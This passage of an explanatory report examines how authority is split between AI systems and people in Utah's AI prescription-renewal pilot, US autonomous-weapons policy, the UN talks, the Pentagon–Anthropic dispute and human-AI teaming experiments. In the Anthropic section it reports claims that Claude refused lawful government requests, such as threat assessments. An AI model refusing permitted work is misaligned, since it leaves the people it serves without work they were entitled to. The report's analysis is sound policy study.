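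The FDA regulates medical products and the states license practitioners. This division assumes that software advises and a licensed person decides. Software that makes the decision itself could count as a product, a practitioner, or both. Some researchers have proposed licensing AI as a practitioner. Utah has instead tried suspending some of its own rules.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Doctronic, a health technology company, runs a pilot in Utah in which AI renews prescriptions that a clinician originally wrote. The pilot began in December 2025, covers about 190 common drugs and charges patients $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The patient answers clinical questions online, and the software reviews the prescription history and either approves the renewal or passes an uncertain case to a physician. The pilot excludes pain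 medication, ADHD drugs and injectables. The software cannot start a treatment or change an existing one.

*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives provider shortages and cost as the reasons for the pilot. AI renewals are meant to keep patients from going without medicine because they can't get or afford an appointment. The case for them has little to do with urgency. A patient who applies a week before the tablets run out loses nothing by waiting a day for a doctor, so the harm from delay is small in the expected-loss comparison.

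Authority passes to the software in phases. In the first, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that this applies to the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system can prescribe autonomously and physicians review a random sample of about 10%. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) describes the second phase as physician review after the fact. By then the patient may already have taken the drug, so the physician can no longer approve or veto the renewal.

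Reviewing 250 cases gives only limited assurance. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one in 84, at 95% confidence. That assumes the physicians would have noticed every error. The company told the state that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but the company did the review itself and the cases were not renewals.

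The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) requires the company to report each month how often physicians agree with the software. High agreement could mean that the software is usually right, or that physicians approve its decisions without much checking. To tell these apart, the state could have physicians judge some cases before seeing the software's answer. Physicians and the software could also miss the same thing if they rely on the same incomplete history. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines part of this problem when it considers whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the health record held by the patient's usual provider.

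About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and the physicians as carrying no more than minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the Office thought unlikely to harm typical users. These results come from the pilot's first phase, in which a physician checked every case. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

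KUER reports that a majority of the state medical licensing board's members signed a letter on 20 April 2026 calling for the pilot's immediate suspension and complaining that the state had not consulted the board. Members worried about particular drugs on the list and about who would be liable. Physicians could not opt their patients out, because the state considered the service to be between the company and the patient.

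Utah's Department of Commerce, which houses both the AI office and the division that licenses professionals, refused. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the department stressed that a licensed physician reviewed every renewal in the first phase, and it promised to involve the board more in future. That review is a reasonable answer to the charge of present danger, but it doesn't address the board's objection to software renewing prescriptions on its own, as it is meant to do in the later phases.

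The agreement leaves responsibility with Doctronic. The company must monitor the system and protect the state against claims, and injured patients keep their legal remedies against it. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. The Office can end the twelve-month arrangement at any time. These terms make it clearer who would pay for a mistake, but they do not show that the software is safe enough to act alone.

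The FDA's position is harder to follow. Its decision-support exemption requires that a professional be able to check the basis of a recommendation, so software that acts without a clinician's review cannot use it. FDA guidance also treats software that recommends treatment directly to patients as a device. Yet according to Becker's, the agency told Politico that the pilot was outside its purview. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled no plan to intervene. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thought the agency might defer to the state or later require the company to comply.

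Utah has since published material on another agreement, for renewing mental-health medication. In that material, the Utah Department of Commerce notes that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care. The department also repeats a condition of the Doctronic agreement that permission to run a pilot is not an endorsement or approval of the technology.

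## Rules for armed forces

Armed forces mostly certify their own systems. A defence ministry typically sets the requirements for a weapon, tests it, trains the crew and decides when both are ready. Because the ministry controls the weapon, the crew and the operation, it is well placed to judge the whole team. But it also wants the weapon in service, and no outside authority can refuse approval.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges states to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers might ask whether forces can aim the weapon at military targets without also hitting civilians. Each state chooses its own procedure and need not publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Such a review could find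 an air-defence battery lawful in principle, but whether a crew can use it lawfully also depends heavily on other conditions, such as how tired the crew is and whether a civilian airport is nearby.

Safety engineers in the US military follow the standard MIL-STD-882E. They rate each hazard by the severity and likelihood of an accident, and the larger the remaining risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. They also rate how much control the software has. If an error could kill someone and nobody could intervene, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code. If the software only informs an operator's decision, they need to analyse only the requirements and architecture. Both cases call for thorough testing. The lighter analysis is reasonable only if the operator can catch the software's errors. The standard is stricter about displays that an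 operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident, so the analysis required for software that recommends firing depends on how engineers classify it.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 therefore requires human oversight of a civilian hospital's sepsis alert but not of an army's targeting software. The Act's preamble describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for military AI, but states have not yet agreed on specific rules.

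### Directive 3000.09

The most detailed public American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. This includes weapons that an operator can override, so the definition covers veto as well as full autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets that an operator has selected.

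Designers of both kinds of weapon system must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity in the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association made the same complaint. Defenders usually argue that the wording allows flexibility, since the right amount of judgement for a torpedo may be wrong for a missile interceptor. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

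Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

Before a weapon is fielded, the reviewers must verify that its capabilities, interface, doctrine and training have together been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. This is closer to certifying a team than anything in the civil rules for cockpits or hospital wards. The military services must also certify that operators have had the necessary training. However, the directive does not specify how many wrong targets a crew must catch in a test, or how quickly. Its goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable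 levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and officials decide what is acceptable.

The directive requires less of the dialogue between crew and machine. The interface must show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to explain the technology and its data sources. But the weapon does not have to be able to take in objections from its crew. If the crew hears over the radio that a track is friendly, they can intervene, but they may have no way to give the system that information.

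Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, as these examples show:

| System | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a given model | Autonomous | Before development and before fielding |
| Automatic battery that defends a staffed base against missiles while a crew supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt |
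| Missile that homes in on a ship chosen by an officer | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| Fire-control software that ranks targets for a crew to choose from | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| Jammer that picks its own targets and disrupts equipment without physical force | Autonomous, non-lethal and non-kinetic | Exempt |

The exemption for the battery covers defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", where asking the crew to approve each shot might take too long. That is a good reason to let the machine fire without approval, but a much weaker reason to skip the senior review, which takes place long before any attack. The Patriot had been in service for decades when it shot down friendly aircraft, so long service is also a weak reason for the exemption, though it may have been the Pentagon's reason. The exemption also depends on the system's intended target, such as a missile, although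 the main worry is that it might hit something else by mistake.

Exempt systems still need testing, operator training and a legal review. The Pentagon's guidance is supposed to require officials to document why a system is exempt, and a working group advises on doubtful cases if a military service asks. A previously approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment have changed substantially. This partly addresses the problem of software updates, but someone still has to decide which updates are substantial.

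The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The directive applies only to the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### Changes in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, sets a target of making new commercial models available to the department within 30 days of their public release. It also requires officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services within 180 days. These terms leave the limits on use to the law and the Pentagon's own policy, so the wording of Directive 3000.09 matters more.

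President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and requires an annual review after that. The new version is supposed to respect the chain of command and fit a policy of faster adoption. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules.

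The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and envisions future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Operators would then move from approving actions towards vetoing them. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

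The Pentagon has said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official attributed a similar position to Directive 3000.09. That may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it and explicitly provides a way to approve weapons that select and engage targets on their own.

In September, Hegseth also sped up approval of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, much as in the expected-loss comparison. Accepting another service's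 review saves time and is safe if the hazard lies in the equipment, but it is less safe if the hazard comes from how a crew uses it, because two units with the same system may differ in training and workload. The memo partly accounts for this by counting a system as a success only if operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely.

Another September memo began planning for a separate autonomous warfare command. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a Senate proposal for a similar command would give it authority over operational testing. The testers would know the work well, but they would belong to the organisation that most wants the systems.

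Congress could make some of these rules harder to change by putting them in a statute, which the Pentagon could not rewrite as it can its own directive. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill emphasises human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Senator Mark Kelly's separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would set requirements for human judgement in the use of force by autonomous weapons.

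### Software that recommends targets

Suppose a program at a headquarters combines drone video, intercepted calls and maps, and recommends bombing a building. An officer approves, and an aircraft drops a guided bomb on the coordinates. If the maps are out of date and the building is now a clinic, the bomb can kill patients and staff even if it works perfectly.

A person chose the bomb's target, so the bomb counts as semi-autonomous at most and needs no senior review. The planning program may fall outside Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapon systems. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, personnel and services they need to be self-sufficient. Software built into a missile battery would presumably qualify, but a planning program that serves many units and weapons might not. Even if it did, it would count as semi-autonomous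 as long as the officer kept control over the choice of targets.

The directive sets no minimum time for that choice. Suppose the program recommends 200 targets a day and 95% of them are correct. An officer who catches only 20% of the errors, the rate assumed earlier for a five-second review, approves eight wrong targets a day. An autonomous weapon with the same record would have had to pass two senior reviews.

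Witnesses made a related argument to the US congressional human rights commission on 16 September 2026, after months of controversy over AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war. They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If they are right, a rule that requires only that a person approve the target would allow hurried decisions as well as careful ones. Establishing how often hurried approval fails would take empirical evidence beyond testimony.

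*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The rules would then cover the headquarters program, and reviewers could look at the map, the program, the officer and the bomb together. It is hard to decide where the chain starts, because a weather forecast or a translation tool can also contribute to a strike. Reviewing every such tool would be slow and mostly pointless. A narrower rule could cover only software that names or ranks targets. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also favours updating the existing definitions, because people don't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

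Article 36 might already cover some of this software, since it applies to means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. A state could reasonably treat a new way of generating targets as a method. But each state interprets the article for itself, so a state that considers the software an office tool need not review it.

### Meaningful human control

Critics of autonomous weapons usually ask for "meaningful human control". They add "meaningful" to exclude a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. In 2015, Horowitz and Paul Scharre, another specialist in military autonomy, proposed three essential components of such control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful; and the weapon is designed and tested, and its operators trained, for effective control.

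The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several of the similar phrases governments use to describe the human role. The United Kingdom refers to "appropriate human oversight" in one policy and to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement" in another. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. The Cove also reports that 42 states supported "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025.

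Critics can object that "meaningful control" is too vague to be a rule. A government could claim that one officer supervising fifty drones has meaningful control, and no one could disprove this from the wording alone. Supporters can correctly reply that the law of war already relies on terms that require judgement, such as "proportionate" and "feasible precautions". But courts clarify such terms by deciding cases, and few targeting decisions reach a court.

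It would be better to turn the phrase into specific limits, such as restricting a weapon to certain kinds of target, to an area with no civilians, or to an hour of operation before a person has to reauthorise it. Directive 3000.09 partly does this by requiring weapons to complete engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further input. But the commander still chooses the limits, which could cover a whole city for a week.

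A different objection is that pressing a button would satisfy the requirement in practice. If officers approve nearly everything they see, the state gets a record of human control without much actual control, and it gets someone to blame. Defenders of the concept can answer that such an officer does not have meaningful control. This is correct by definition, but it doesn't help an inspector who sees only a log full of approvals.

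In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of meaningful human control that does not depend on a person pressing a button. A system meets it if it responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, and if its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it. Under the first condition, a battery that would fire on an airliner whose transponder had failed is not under proper control, however many people approve the shot. The second requires that somebody in the chain of design and command understood that this could happen.

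This account gives reviewers something to investigate, but it moves much of the control from the moment of firing to design and planning. Some critics would not accept that, because if a person must make each decision to kill, neither good design nor certification can replace that decision.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that, before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding.

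The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), countries gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument, which could still be a binding protocol, and to recommend its legal status. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

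Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, adds that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian procedural objections. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

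The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Some observers suggest that states prepare for a process outside the convention. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions took this route, which avoids the veto but does not bind states that refuse to join. A treaty without the main military powers might still stigmatize the weapons or affect what those powers' allies buy.

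Even a strong treaty would probably not cover programs that recommend targets to an officer, because the talks concern systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. A state could then comply by adding a quick approval step, unless the treaty also specified what the officer must know and how much time the officer must have before approving a target.

### Supplier limits and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

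A company can also try to set rules through its contracts. The AI company Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that negotiations broke down because the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the technology for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

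Anthropic said that current models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. The Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse a lawful task when commanders needed it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the Pentagon's case, cites court records of Claude refusing some government requests, including ones involving threat assessments and classified documents. An unexpected refusal during an operation is a failure that a safety review should consider. A limit known in advance is easier to manage because planners can choose another tool.

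Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and given it no chance to respond. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a procurement law, upholding its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

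The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Even Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms, and it left the department free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Neither case decided how much human control a weapon needs.

A supplier's terms can act as rules for a customer that accepts them, can't easily replace the product, and can't hide a breach. Technical restrictions may work even when the supplier can't see what the customer is doing, as on a classified network. The terms stop working when a competitor offers a similar model without them, or when the customer can modify its own copy. NSPM-11 weakens them further by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces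 depend on, and to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

Pilots must follow the limits that a manufacturer sets in an aircraft's flight manual because the aviation authority approves the manual and the law makes it binding. No comparable authority backs an AI company's terms for military use, so they last only as long as the customer agrees to them. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons might also not stop an officer from approving one of Claude's target recommendations every five seconds.

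## Experiments on team performance and authority

In experiments, people and AI together do not, on average, decide better than the AI alone, although rules that require a person to approve a machine's recommendation usually assume that they do. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They converted the results into 370 effect sizes using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by how widely scores vary. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

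| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against its better member, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when the task was to decide | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when the task was to create | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

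Decision tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks involved producing something open-ended, such as a text. The estimated gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between it and the loss on decision tasks is statistically significant. The gain over people working alone is probably overstated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favoured studies in which AI helped people.

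Team performance depends more on whether the person or the AI is better at the task than on the kind of task. In one set of experiments in the meta-analysis, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to overrule it.

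The hotel-review experiment shows how such data can be used in the expected-loss comparison. If people overruled a fifth of the AI's right answers, they must have overruled about 39% of its wrong ones to reach 69% accuracy. To match the AI's own accuracy of 73%, they would have needed to overrule 54% of its wrong answers.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. The meta-analysis therefore provides evidence about advice and approval, but almost none about veto. Only three experiments divided the task between person and machine in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

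Most of these experiments also measured overall accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if that person prevents rare but very serious errors. An accuracy score therefore cannot test the usual argument for having a weapons officer or a second pilot, which is that they prevent such errors.

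### Practice and feedback

Participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the machine. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether a decision was right, and the median number of trials was 30. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback.

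Teams that received feedback did slightly better on average than their better member (g = 0.12), while teams without feedback did worse (−0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a gap between them was tentative. The gap was larger when the AI also gave explanations. None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so some other feature of the ten papers could explain the result.

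If feedback does help, some operators are better placed to get it than others. An instructor can tell a pilot after a simulator session that the machine's diversion was wrong, but a doctor who gives antibiotics because of an alert seldom finds out whether the patient would have recovered without them. Berger and colleagues accept that late or noisy feedback hinders learning, so years on a ward might teach a doctor less about a sepsis alert than a few days of well-designed simulation.

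### Trials with language models

Trials of language models fit the pattern fairly well. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group.

In a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, published as *From Tool to Teammate*, the clinician and the model each assessed a case independently, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed. This clearly improved clinicians' accuracy, which was 85% when the model gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either joint procedure, so there was no sign that the clinicians'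 input improved on the model's accuracy.

The results for creative work are more favourable. In a 2025 field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that individuals working with AI developed product ideas as good as those of two-person teams without it. Harang Ju and Sinan Aral paired over 2,000 people with either another person or a language-model agent to make advertisements. People paired with an agent produced more per worker and wrote better text, but pairs of people made better images. In a field test, the two groups' advertisements performed about equally well.

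All four trials used models of the GPT-4 generation, which newer models have since surpassed, so the machines' scores are out of date. As models improve, the machine is more likely to outperform the human, and human-machine combinations have done worst when it does. But the trials used written cases, which leave out what a doctor learns by looking at a patient, and none of the participants had to decide within seconds.

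### As the machine takes over more

Older research covers what happens as automation takes over more of a task. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine counted as more automated if it handled later stages of the task, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information, or did more within a stage.

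Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and measured how closely the rankings for automation and performance agreed, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51) and somewhat lower workload (−0.24). It also went with poorer situation awareness (−0.29) and worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34). The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

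The trade-off seemed much steeper in six experiments that moved from automation that analyses information to automation that selects an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Designers often cite this boundary, but judging from their individual results, only two of the six experiments measured recovery from a breakdown, so the −0.90 is better treated as a hypothesis than as an estimate.

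If this finding holds, the losses begin at a lower level of automation than the aviation rules might suggest. EASA's levels give the pilot full authority both over a machine that only displays the battery's charge and over one that recommends a diversion. But the machine that recommends a diversion has already selected an action, and a pilot who routinely accepts its choices may be less ready to choose when it fails. In the 2014 results, each step up in automation also seemed to bring some loss, so an intermediate level may not avoid the trade-off.

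The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). They found no loss of performance with more automation, and awareness improved on their measure. They concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

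Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, but they have a strong objection to the simulator test, in which a plant valve failed while the software that guided operators through their procedures kept working. More help from working software should make a valve failure easier to handle. The experiment did not include the harder case, in which the software stops or gives wrong guidance. It also did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, and operators rated themselves as more out of the loop as automation increased.

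The dispute over the lumberjack effect leaves a certifier without a reliable figure for experts. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe tested experts at three realistic levels of automation in a complex control simulation, and reports that the results validated some laboratory findings. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments on simpler tasks can ever predict performance in a complex system, because a complex system behaves in ways that can't be seen by studying its parts. That would be a reason to test each team in its own setting, whichever side is right about the lumberjack effect.

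### A drone crew with a synthetic pilot

Most of the experiments so far involve one person and an adviser. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, gave a machine a full role in a three-member crew that flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. The navigator planned the route and set speed and altitude limits, the pilot flew the drone, and the photographer operated the camera. They communicated by text chat.

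The navigator told the pilot about each target, the pilot and photographer agreed on an altitude and airspeed that suited the camera, and the photographer then told both colleagues whether the picture was good. If a message came late, the aircraft could reach the target before the crew was ready.

The US Air Force's research laboratory built the synthetic pilot on a computer model of human thought and gave it a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It scored 889 in 120 test runs with simple software partners. By that measure it outperformed the human pilots it would replace, who averaged 767 in the team experiment, but they had to work with human colleagues.

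*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared ten crews with a synthetic pilot, ten with an inexperienced participant as pilot and ten with a highly trained experimenter as pilot. Each crew flew five 40-minute missions.

| Measure | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced human pilot | Trained experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall team performance | Lower | Lower, about the same as synthetic | Highest |
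| Efficiency at each target | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Overcoming unexpected problems | Lower | Lower, about the same as synthetic | Highest |

The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* reports that effective crews in this task "push" more information than they "pull", meaning that members send what a colleague will need before the colleague asks. Crews with the synthetic pilot pushed less. A photographer who has to ask for the altitude must write a message and wait for an answer before adjusting the camera. These delays lowered the crew's efficiency score at a target, which fell by one point for every second spent there and by 200 for a missed or bad photograph.

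The machine's human colleagues also picked up its habit of asking, and the crew's communication became rigid. Crews with the trained experimenter varied their communication moderately and performed best, while the inexperienced human crews were less stable.

This is the clearest experimental case for certifying a team as well as its members. The synthetic pilot would have passed tests of flying skill with a better score than the average human, but those tests would not have shown that its colleagues had to extract information from it.

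People's expectations may explain part of the effect. In an earlier experiment from the same project, every pilot was a human participant, but some crews believed that theirs was synthetic. Those crews planned less and were slower at targets. They also reported a lower workload and liked the pilot more, so a satisfaction survey would have favored them despite their worse performance.

In a third experiment, crews faced failures over ten missions while a person secretly played the synthetic pilot. As the missions went on, crews overcame more failures of ordinary automation, such as the displays, but fewer failures of the pilot. They handled cyberattacks poorly. Familiarity with a teammate may therefore not make its errors easier to deal with, contrary to what Wood's comparison with dog handlers suggests.

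Current language models would understand the chat far better than the synthetic pilot did, but they mostly respond to requests, so whether one would volunteer the altitude at the right moment depends on how its designers set it up. The search-and-rescue experiment in *When robots reshape teams* could not test this because its navigator, a person in some teams and a remotely controlled robot in others, spoke only when a teammate asked for suggestions. This restriction kept the information equal and isolated the effect of the robot, but it also prevented the navigator from volunteering information, the behaviour that mattered most in the drone crew.

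### Approval, veto and task allocation

In 2002 Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper compared approval and veto in an experiment with twelve participants, who supervised one, two or four simulated drones. They controlled the drones manually, approved the software's proposals, or let the software act unless they vetoed it. The software was always right for half of the participants and right 95% of the time for the others. Approval had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and veto. Having to approve proposals probably kept participants attentive without leaving them to do everything themselves. Twelve people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the simulated drones are long out of date.

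*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a similar comparison for weapons. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled the release. Under full automation, the computer did everything. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled the release, and the study recommends that they keep that control. But response time shows only how alert pilots are, not how many wrong targets they would refuse, and the case for leaving release to them depends on those refusals.

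Operators' preferences depend on which decisions they give up to the AI. Agbeyibor (2024), in *Joint ISR Collab with Autonomous Pilots*, varied the authority of an AI pilot that flew with a surveillance crew. Participants disliked a mode in which the AI could reject their instructions. Their clear favourite was one in which they kept full control of navigation while the AI avoided enemy weapons, which left them free to plan ahead. They also complained that the AI did not explain its decisions, so they may have disliked its refusals partly because they were unexplained.

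In a 2015 study by Matthew Gombolay and colleagues, participants assembled kits with a robot and a human assistant. Either the participant, the robot, or both together allocated the tasks. Teams were faster when the robot allocated some or all of the tasks, and participants preferred to hand over this authority. When they allocated the work themselves, they tended to take on a disproportionate share.

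These findings are compatible. A robot that decides who fetches a part takes over a chore, whereas an AI pilot that refuses a turn overrides the crew's decision. Inagaki and Sheridan's drivers made the same distinction between automatic braking and blocked lane changes. Gombolay's team later found that people knew less about what their teammates were doing when the robot controlled the schedule. Operators who hand over task allocation may therefore become less able to take it back, even if they are happy with the arrangement.

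Experimenters have begun to study similar questions with language-model agents. In a 2025 study of 248 people, Gaole He and colleagues had agents plan and then carry out simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card, and varied how much people took part in each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people were involved where necessary during execution. The main danger was that people too readily trusted plans that looked plausible but were wrong. Approving a plan at the start is convenient, but it may catch fewer errors than checking the important steps.

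None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the veto window's length. The right length also depends on how many machines an operator supervises. Suppose an operator needs eight seconds to check a proposal and has a 20-second window to veto it. If three drones make proposals at once, the operator can check only two in time, and the third takes effect unchecked. If the operator had to approve each proposal, the third would wait another four seconds. A window that is long enough for one machine can therefore be too short for several, so a regulatory approval that specifies the window should also limit the number of machines.

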